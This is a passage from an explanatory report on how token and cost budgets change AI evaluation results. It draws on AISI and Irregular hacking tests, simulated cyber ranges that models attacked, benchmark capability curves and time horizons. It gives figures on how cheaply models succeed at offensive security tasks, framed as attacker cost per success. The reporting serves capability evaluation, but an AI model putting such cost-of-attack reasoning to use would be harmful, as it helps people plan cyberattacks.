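Token limits can also distort the scores of agents, though agents' limits are far larger than the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed for a puzzle. On every turn, the scaffold sends the model a record of the work so far, and evaluators who count all tokens count that record each time. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, 500 turns use 50 million.

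In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports the results of hacking tests of this length. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private challenges. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction to keep the long runs going.

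### Successes that came late

Older and newer models both did substantially better with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

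success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(budget)

Here b is the number of percentage points that each doubling adds. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but uses five times as many extra tokens. The pattern held up to the largest budget AISI tested, though it must eventually end because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

AISI also uses illustrative figures, not measurements, to show how a larger budget could push a score across a safety threshold. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million.

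The long runs were fairly cheap. AISI's runs averaged about $10 and all cost less than $60. Irregular's cost under $1 for easy challenges and about $20 for most hard ones, though a few cost close to $100. The total grows with the number of tasks and attempts, so at $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 challenges in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 per model.

AISI says its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also cannot say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold, although models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long run. It cites METR's results as a sign that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

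### Cost per success

A larger budget raises the success rate, but it also makes every failure more expensive. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (2025) proposes a measure that combines the two effects. Expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, which is the same as

cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

Irregular gives results for a leading model on two of its challenges.

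| Challenge | Turn limit | Success rate | Average cost, all runs | Average cost, successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 100 | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 1,000 | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The success rate is only 1.7%, but many criminals can afford $224. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such a task as practically solved. That is reasonable when an attacker can try many targets and loses nothing by failing, but less so, as Irregular acknowledges, when a failed attempt alerts the defenders, because the attacker may get only one or two tries.

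Successful runs cost less because they stop when they reach the goal, while failing runs often continue to the budget limit. On the network challenge, the difference is more than fivefold. If every successful run cost $10 or less, a limit of $10 per run would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to at most $240. The average cost of the successful runs does not show whether they all cost that little, since the average can be low even if a few were expensive.

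To see how the measure changes with the budget, suppose an evaluator runs a hard task 100 times and tokens cost $0.20 per million. One run succeeds after 2 million tokens, four after 5 million, seven after 10 million, six after 20 million and two after 50 million. The other 80 never succeed.

| Budget per run | Successes | Tokens used by all 100 runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 200 million | $40.00 |
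| 5 million | 5 | 497 million | $19.88 |
| 10 million | 12 | 972 million | $16.20 |
| 20 million | 18 | 1,852 million | $20.58 |
| 50 million | 20 | 4,312 million | $43.12 |

At 2 million tokens, nearly every run stops before it can succeed, so the evaluator pays for 100 runs and gets one success. The cost per success falls as the budget becomes large enough for runs to succeed. Past 10 million it rises again, because most of the extra tokens go to runs that would never succeed. Raising the budget from 20 to 50 million costs $492 and produces two more successes, or $246 each. AISI and Irregular measured curves of this shape on their difficult challenges.

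AISI suggests finding the lowest point of the curve to get the most out of a capability estimate without using too many tokens. The lowest point is the budget that takes the fewest tokens per success, on average, for someone who can retry as often as they like, but it can underestimate what the model can do. In the example, it falls at 10 million tokens, where the success rate is 12%, while the rate at 50 million is 20%.

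Under AISI's logarithmic rule, the two budgets can be very far apart. Let B₀ be the budget at which a task first becomes solvable, and suppose that nearly all runs fail and so use the whole budget B. The cost per success is then proportional to

B / ln(B/B₀)

which is lowest when ln(B/B₀) = 1, or at about 2.7 times B₀. The success rate keeps rising well beyond that.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports the same pattern in a test of security agents. Raising the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76.1% to 86.4% and its cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. An evaluator who chose the cheaper setting would have measured a success rate about ten points lower.

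Cost per success is still useful for deciding when to stop, because evaluators can compare it with an attacker's budget. If they are worried about criminals with $1,000 to spend, they can keep going until a success would cost much more than that. The measure is undefined for a task that no run has solved, and Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. Zero successes after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't solve the task than zero after $2.

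Dollar costs also change when developers change their prices, as ARC Prize's o3 figures did. Irregular therefore recommends either repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts alongside dollar costs.

### A simulated network at 10 and 100 million tokens

Each hacking challenge tests one skill. AISI also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to complete a long chain of dependent steps. The Last Ones represents a company's network and has 32 steps. Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system and has seven.

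*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the operator.

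The 59% appears to be a relative gain in steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, and a 59% increase from 9.8 steps gives 15.6. Increasing the budget tenfold therefore added about six steps for Opus 4.6, while 18 months of new models had added about eight at a fixed budget.

No model finished the company network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026. The table gives results with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

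| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | not given | 6 of 10 |

AISI tested the two versions about a month apart, under the same model name. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six finishes could easily be chance. The May version's three finishes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower are better evidence that it had improved, because no earlier model had finished that range.

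AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) adds that no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens, generous by 2025 standards, would have concluded that no model could complete the attack. With a limit of 100 million, the same evaluator would have seen GPT-5.5 complete it in three of ten attempts and the May version of Mythos Preview in six of ten.

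AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of its hacking challenges and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to be too small for the longest tasks. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and the data include only tasks that some agent solved, so the token needs of unsolved tasks are unknown.

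The number of steps completed can overstate progress. In the study by Folkerts and colleagues, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps covered only about 6 of the 14 hours the researchers estimated a human expert would need. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole task, so the human comparison is uncertain.

Success on the range is also a limited guide to real attacks. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems when given access to the network, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

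### Cases where a larger budget did not help

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) found almost no benefit from extra tokens. Government bodies from several countries carried out the exercise, with AISI leading the cybersecurity part. They tested two anonymised models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of hacking challenges, with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens.

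Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench hardly changed its success rate, even though the model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed attempts, because it usually gave up earlier. The researchers used the completed runs to estimate success rates at smaller limits and found that both models had mostly stopped improving before 1 million tokens.

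A run that reaches its limit is a missing observation, so a high share of cut-off runs doesn't prove hidden ability. When the researchers filled in some of Model E's missing outcomes, they were mostly failures. Model E also made the same tool call, with the same inputs, at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F.

The result is compatible with the study by AISI and Irregular, because 5 million tokens is a tenth of AISI's limit and a single doubling may add only a few points. Model E solved only about 10% of Cybench, so a small gain would be hard to detect. Seah and colleagues conclude that the token limit did not cause Model E's failures. Their evidence supports this well up to 5 million tokens, but they did not test larger budgets.

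Kassianik and colleagues compared AI agents' performance at hacking and defence. For defence they used BOTS v1, a public exercise in which an analyst answers 31 questions about two security incidents by searching computer logs. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 93.9% of the points and cost $28.80 for the whole test. DeepSeek v4 Pro cost $71.82, the most in the main comparison, but earned only 77.8%.

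The researchers used completed runs to calculate what each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80, because comparing different models does not show how a larger budget affects a single model.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 limit | Cybench, full run | BOTS v1, $0.80 limit | BOTS v1, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
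| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Extra money helped Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash much more on hacking than on defence, while GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. This is partly because GPT-5.5 was already close to the maximum score on Cybench, and Opus 4.8 on BOTS v1, so they had little left to gain there.

DeepSeek v4 Flash is the clearest case of a larger budget making little difference. When the researchers reran it with a limit of $4.20 instead of $2.10, its score on BOTS v1 rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They say the extra money buys more searches after the agent has already missed the important evidence. However, the test stopped every attempt after 250 messages. DeepSeek v4 Flash reached that limit in 8 of 93 attempts with the smaller budget and 14 of 93 with the larger one, so it could not always spend the extra money.

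BOTS v1 is also old and public. GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 50.0% from the questions alone, without access to the logs. If a model can answer half of a test from memory or by guessing, a larger budget cannot improve that half, so the curve will look flatter than it would on new incidents. The evidence that defence responds less to compute than hacking does is therefore weak. It also comes from budgets of a few dollars, well below the average cost of AISI's long runs.

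### Whether the change began in November 2025

AISI says extra budget rarely changed results before November 2025, because many models soon stopped making progress. They lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. That date is more than a year after OpenAI released the early version of o1.

There is some evidence that the older pattern was real. Model E's results were flat between 1 and 5 million tokens, although nobody outside the exercise knows when its developer released it. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* (2025) also reports that success on its hardest private challenges was near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. A bigger budget does little for a model that cannot make any progress on a task, so a jump in ability could suddenly make budgets matter.

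Other results suggest an earlier and more gradual change. In December 2024, o1 was still solving new Cybench challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off. In AISI's own long runs, models released before November 2025 also made substantial gains. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed AISI's data on ten models and found that all of them, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. They set a low bar for improvement, at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so this does not show that the older models gained as much as the newer ones.

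The date may also reflect what evaluators were doing. A run of 50 million tokens is practical only with compaction or a similar method. Irregular credits the late-2025 jump to better scaffolds and training data as well as better reasoning. In AISI's published comparison of hacking scores, the 50-million-token results start with models from August 2025, and older models were run with at most 2.5 million tokens. AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track cyber time horizons, the length of task that models can complete, because it needs to compare models over several years.

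Very long runs most likely began to help a lot on hard hacking tasks in November 2025. Inference compute had mattered since o1, but at first mainly by allowing longer reasoning before an answer or more attempts at a question. To use 50 million tokens well, an agent also has to keep track of hundreds of turns of work and recover from its mistakes, and those abilities seem to have developed later.

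A plateau measured on one generation of models is a poor basis for setting the token budget for the next. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had stopped improving within 100 million tokens, apparently because it could not complete the later steps. Opus 4.6, released five months later, was still improving at that limit. The oldest model in their 50-million-token data is o3, so it is unknown how far o1 would have got with the same budget and scaffold.

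## Score curves on seven benchmarks

Most of the evidence that larger budgets raise scores came from hacking tasks. In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues published a test of whether the pattern holds in other fields. They ran six models on five benchmarks under the same rules and added AISI's existing data on two more, its hacking challenges and The Last Ones.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap per run |
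|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carries out jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software so that it passes a set of tests | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves very hard mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answers medical conversations, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-level questions without tools | 100 | 5 million |

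The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions, for a total of 23,880 runs.

Without feedback, the model received the same acknowledgement after every submission, right or wrong. With oracle feedback, the software reported whether the answer was correct, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. After any other submission, the model received a standard prompt to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

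A run could include up to 999 submissions, but a repetition check ended many runs much earlier. When a model had submitted three or more answers in a row without using a tool in between, GPT-4o mini compared them, and the run stopped if they all meant the same thing.

Every run used the same scaffold with the same compaction, so the study cannot show how much of any gain came from compaction.

### Drawing the curve

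Let s_i be the final score of run i. It is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, except on HealthBench, where it is the highest score of any submission. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The capability curve at t tokens is then

S(t) = (1/N) Σ_i s_i · [κ_i ≤ t]

where N is the number of runs and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose a model makes five runs, and three of them succeed, after 0.5, 2 and 8 million tokens. The curve is at zero until 0.5 million, then rises to 20%, to 40% at 2 million and to 60% at 8 million. One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget as well.

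To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The gain g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as having reached a plateau if g was below 1, meaning that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. That threshold is very fine for the amount of data. A model made 1,000 runs on a benchmark of 100 tasks, so three successes during the last doubling would put its curve at the threshold. On FrontierMath it made only 120 runs, so a single success during the last doubling would make its curve count as still rising.

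### How much the larger budgets added

To measure gains over usual practice, McFadyen and colleagues converted published limits into total tokens. For example, the Terminal-Bench leaderboard allows between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task. They checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where those limits would have applied, and got a range of about 0.9 to 7.3 million. For SWE-Bench Pro the range was 0.5 to 16 million. The table gives gains from the top of each range. Its last column is the gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets.

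| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

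McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. This fits SWE-Bench Pro better than Terminal-Bench, where the gain is small mainly because the increase from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is small. Terminal-Bench scores improved almost as fast per tenfold increase in tokens as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the cap.

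The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. Each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that newer models may have been trained on some of these public problems.

In July 2026 AISI summarised the same work for a general audience and reported that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%, starting from 1 million tokens instead of the most generous published limits. AISI does not say whether it means percentage points or a relative increase. If the increase is relative and applies to Terminal-Bench, where the models solved 65.7% of tasks on average at the cap, it equals about 13 points, ten times the June figure. The July starting point is probably closer to ordinary practice on Terminal-Bench, because the median time limit on its leaderboard is 15 minutes and only the longest tasks get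 3.3 hours.

HealthBench scores are flat under either method, and every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The repetition guard ended all the HealthBench runs without feedback and 99.5% of those with it, so almost no run used its full budget of 10 million tokens. This shows that the models soon ran out of different answers in this set-up. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the scaffold or the marking may have hidden some improvement.

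### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher by solving additional tasks or by solving the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separated these two effects and measured how many tokens each solution used.

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which rules out a single lucky success.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
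- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens that a model needs to solve those tasks.

Each benchmark has its own regression, with the model's release date and the task's difficulty as inputs. The table shows the resulting estimates of the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty. It leaves out The Last Ones, which is a single task.

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Tokens per solution |
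|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| AISI hacking challenges | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on every benchmark, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking challenges, most of the gains in reach came on the harder tasks.

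Efficiency is harder to compare, because newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the tasks that every model could solve, newer models still used fewer tokens on the same four benchmarks, though the saving on the hacking challenges shrank from 75% to 60%. FrontierMath had only four such tasks, too few to analyse.

AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even though their average scores were higher. It has not yet published that analysis, and with only a few runs per task, some of the declines will be due to chance.

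### Resubmission and oracle feedback

Letting a model submit more than once raised the score on all five benchmarks. The table shows the increase from the first submission to the highest score reached. For this comparison, McFadyen and colleagues converted HealthBench scores to pass or fail, using the median score of 0.38 as the pass mark.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
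|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Models had no tools on the exam, so feedback gave them a check they could not do themselves. They also kept finding new correct answers for longer on the exam, where they needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the total gain, compared with three or four on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench they needed 14 submissions without feedback and five with it.

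Oracle feedback belongs in a test if the model's users can check its answers. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether an exploit worked. Someone asking an expert question usually has no way to check the answer, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends on feedback that would rarely exist in practice. McFadyen and colleagues had at least removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have answered by trying each option.

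In the condition without feedback, a run counts as a success if any submission was correct, even though neither the model nor a user would know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but this can only be true of the last submission, because resubmitting without feedback raised that benchmark's score by 12.7 points. The conclusions about serial and parallel compute held under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

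### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to compare serial with parallel compute, measured by pass@k. To simulate ten short attempts, they took ten long runs and counted only what each achieved in the first tenth of the budget. The total compute budget is the same in both columns and equals the benchmark's cap.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
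|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Parallel runs helped most on the two benchmarks where models only write answers. On the other three, a model must work for a long time before it has anything to submit, so short runs help only when the total budget is large. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget across parallel runs. On FrontierMath, the three newest did better with one long run than with ten short ones, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench.

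Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably noise. GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and its marks differed from the shared verdict of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low. That would be true of an average, but pass@10 needs only one of ten answers to pass. If every answer deserved 0.25, the pass mark were 0.38 and the errors were independent, a single answer would pass about 29% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 97% of the time. The real errors cluster on particular questions, which makes the effect smaller. False passes are not a problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same marker accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, although it rejected 22 of 184 correct ones.

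Much longer runs show more clearly where additional serial compute stops helping. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) let four commercial agents work for up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into the smallest space. Solutions to these problems can be better or worse, but there is no final answer. The study converted each agent's best solution so far into an Elo rating, a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

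Fresh attempts provide a standard of comparison. If all attempts are equally likely to be the best, the best of n attempts beats the best of m others with odds of n to m, so the gain from more attempts is

Elo gain = 400 · log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many fresh attempts therefore adds 400 points. The agents at first improved faster than fresh attempts would have, but after the first few compactions they improved no faster, and eventually more slowly. This may be because an agent commits early to an approach and finds it increasingly hard to abandon.

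On one packing puzzle, the agent's rate of improvement fell below the 400-point standard at 38 million tokens. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which means they would win about 82% and 89% of comparisons. The paper presents three sessions as the prediction of its rule, but the rule divides the total by 38 million and rounds down, which gives two. Three was the best of the six splits the researchers tried, so the result supports a moderate split on this puzzle more than the rule.

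### When more reasoning hurts

By construction, McFadyen and colleagues' curves can never fall. Once a run has succeeded, it counts as a success at every larger budget, even if the model later abandons the right answer. Hariri and colleagues define the curve by the answer that the system would actually return at budget B:

G(B) = E[U(answer returned at budget B)]

U is the quality of the answer, and E is the average over tasks and the system's randomness. This definition does not require the curve to rise.

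Longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes five main tasks built to find the conditions under which this happens, and reports that some models did worse on them as their reasoning grew longer. The models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The five tasks show that the effect exists but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use. A benchmark that scores the best of many submissions would miss the effect however common it is.

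### Reading a small budget off a long run

Another weakness is that the left-hand end of the curve may be too low. McFadyen and colleagues' score at 1 million tokens comes from runs that could continue to 10 million, and a model told it had only 1 million might plan differently and submit earlier. If so, the curve exaggerates the gain from a larger budget.

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) tested the effect of telling an agent its budget. The agents answered questions by searching the web, with a limit on how many times they could use each tool. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions.

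| Told the remaining budget? | Limit per tool | Average searches used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| No | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% |

Knowing the budget helped agents about as much as having ten times the budget. Scores vary by about a point between repeated runs. The agents that knew their budget also received advice on using tools at different budget levels, so the information alone may help less. In the middle row, the uninformed agent used only 14 of its 100 searches because it stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck. A higher limit could not help it, so its scores reached a false plateau.

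However, many models cannot use budget information well. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that models with 4 and 9 billion parameters struggled to finish within budget even when they saw the total and remaining budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more budget they would need, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness.

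*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports that agents often ran out of tokens even though they were told they had 5 million. The researchers repeated the 21 runs that the software had cut off, without the cut-off, and some improved substantially. Poor budget tracking explained only part of the agents' weak results, because other agents stopped too early with tokens left.

Estimating scores at small budgets from long runs therefore probably introduces a minor error for models that ignore their budgets and a larger one for models that learn to manage them. McFadyen and colleagues could measure this error by running a sample of tasks with a limit of 1 million tokens, telling the model the limit, and comparing the results with their curve.

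### Sharing one budget among many questions

Nearly all of these tests give each task its own budget, but in real work an agent may have to divide one budget among several problems. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* by giving seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, each exam with a single token budget. The models could see how many points each question was worth.

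The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared, and how many points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much effort they spent on it. On the 20-question exams, the five open-weight models seriously attempted only 40% of the questions on average. The two stronger models, versions of DeepSeek-V4, attempted 23% and 29%. In one set of 10-question exams, about a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

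Prompting the open-weight models to plan raised their coverage of the 20-question exams from 40% to 54%, but they still did not favour questions that took less work or were worth more points. When the hardest questions were worth the fewest points, putting them first lowered the DeepSeek models' scores by an average of 16 to 19 points compared with putting the easiest first.

A longer exam leaves fewer tokens per question, so some loss of coverage is unavoidable. The fairer comparison is with an equal split, in which the model answers each question separately with its share of the same budget. Compared with the equal split, the model scored 2.6 points higher on the shared budget with five questions, about the same with ten, and 5.0 points lower with 20. The other questions also couldn't distract the model in the separate runs, so dividing its tokens poorly may not explain the whole gap.

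This limits what we can learn from a capability curve about an agent with a large job. If we apply a curve built from separate tasks to such a job, we assume that someone else has already divided up the compute, and current models seem to be bad at dividing it themselves.

### What evaluators should report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of budgets and, where possible, say whether gains come from reach, reliability or efficiency. The resulting curve shows what both well-funded users and people with little money could achieve. They also recommend that evaluators document and justify the number of submissions, the feedback and the split between serial and parallel compute. To track progress, they recommend comparing models at matched budgets across the same wide range, because newer models often outperform older ones only at the upper end.

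Published practice is far from this. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboard pages for their seven benchmarks. The table shows how many left out each basic fact.

| Missing information | Sources, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Limit on turns | 57 |
| Limit on cost | 57 |
| Time limit | 47 |
| Token budget | 42 |
| Number of runs per task | 34 |
| Submissions allowed per run | 28 |

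Some of these sources may have set no limit, but a reader cannot know that unless it is reported. Adding the missing facts would take almost no effort, whereas measuring a full curve can require hundreds of runs of several million tokens for each model.

To reduce that cost, AISI is working on forecasting high-budget scores from cheaper runs and on defining a minimum informative budget for each benchmark by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. The second method needs a record of why runs ended. Without one, it could set the minimum for HealthBench at about 16,000 tokens, although the flat curve there came from runs that the repetition guard had stopped.

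## Time horizons and the measured speed of progress

A capability curve describes one model over many budgets, but people who track how fast AI is improving usually want one number per model. The most widely used is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure for software work in 2025, and AISI uses it for hacking. An evaluator has to choose a token limit before calculating a horizon, and that choice affects both the horizon and how quickly it appears to grow.

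### From success rates to hours

Kwa and colleagues began by timing people. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from one second to about 30 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the skilled professionals who succeeded. Researchers estimated the rest. Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, and a logistic curve connected its success rate to the length of the task:

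p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% horizon. β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. This was roughly the case for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

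A time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and a model usually finishes much faster. The horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

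METR now runs each task six times and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens, aiming for a limit high enough that the success rate levels off. For its cyber horizons, AISI deliberately sets a limit below that point, at 2.5 million tokens per task, and acknowledged in May 2026 that this understates what models can do. AISI reports the 80% horizon. It had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

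### Why a token limit removes the longest tasks first

Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed token limit affects them most. All the numbers in the following example are invented. With unlimited tokens, a new model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1, so it succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 16/(16 + t). Its successful runs use between 0.5 million and 8 million tokens per hour of human work, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 2 million.

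| Human time | No limit | 2 million tokens | 32 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 47% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The smaller limit has no effect on 15-minute tasks, but it cuts the model's success rate on four-hour tasks from 80% to zero. The longest tasks the model completes 80% of the time take about 25 minutes under the smaller limit and four hours under the larger one.

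An older model whose 50% horizon with unlimited tokens is 2 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes with 2 million tokens and 30 minutes with 32 million. It gains little from the larger limit because it fails most long tasks anyway. The new model's horizon is eight times as long as the old one's with 32 million tokens, but only about 1.3 times as long with 2 million. If the two models came out a year apart, an evaluator using the larger limit would report three doublings, while one using the smaller limit would report less than half a doubling.

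### Two budgets and two speeds

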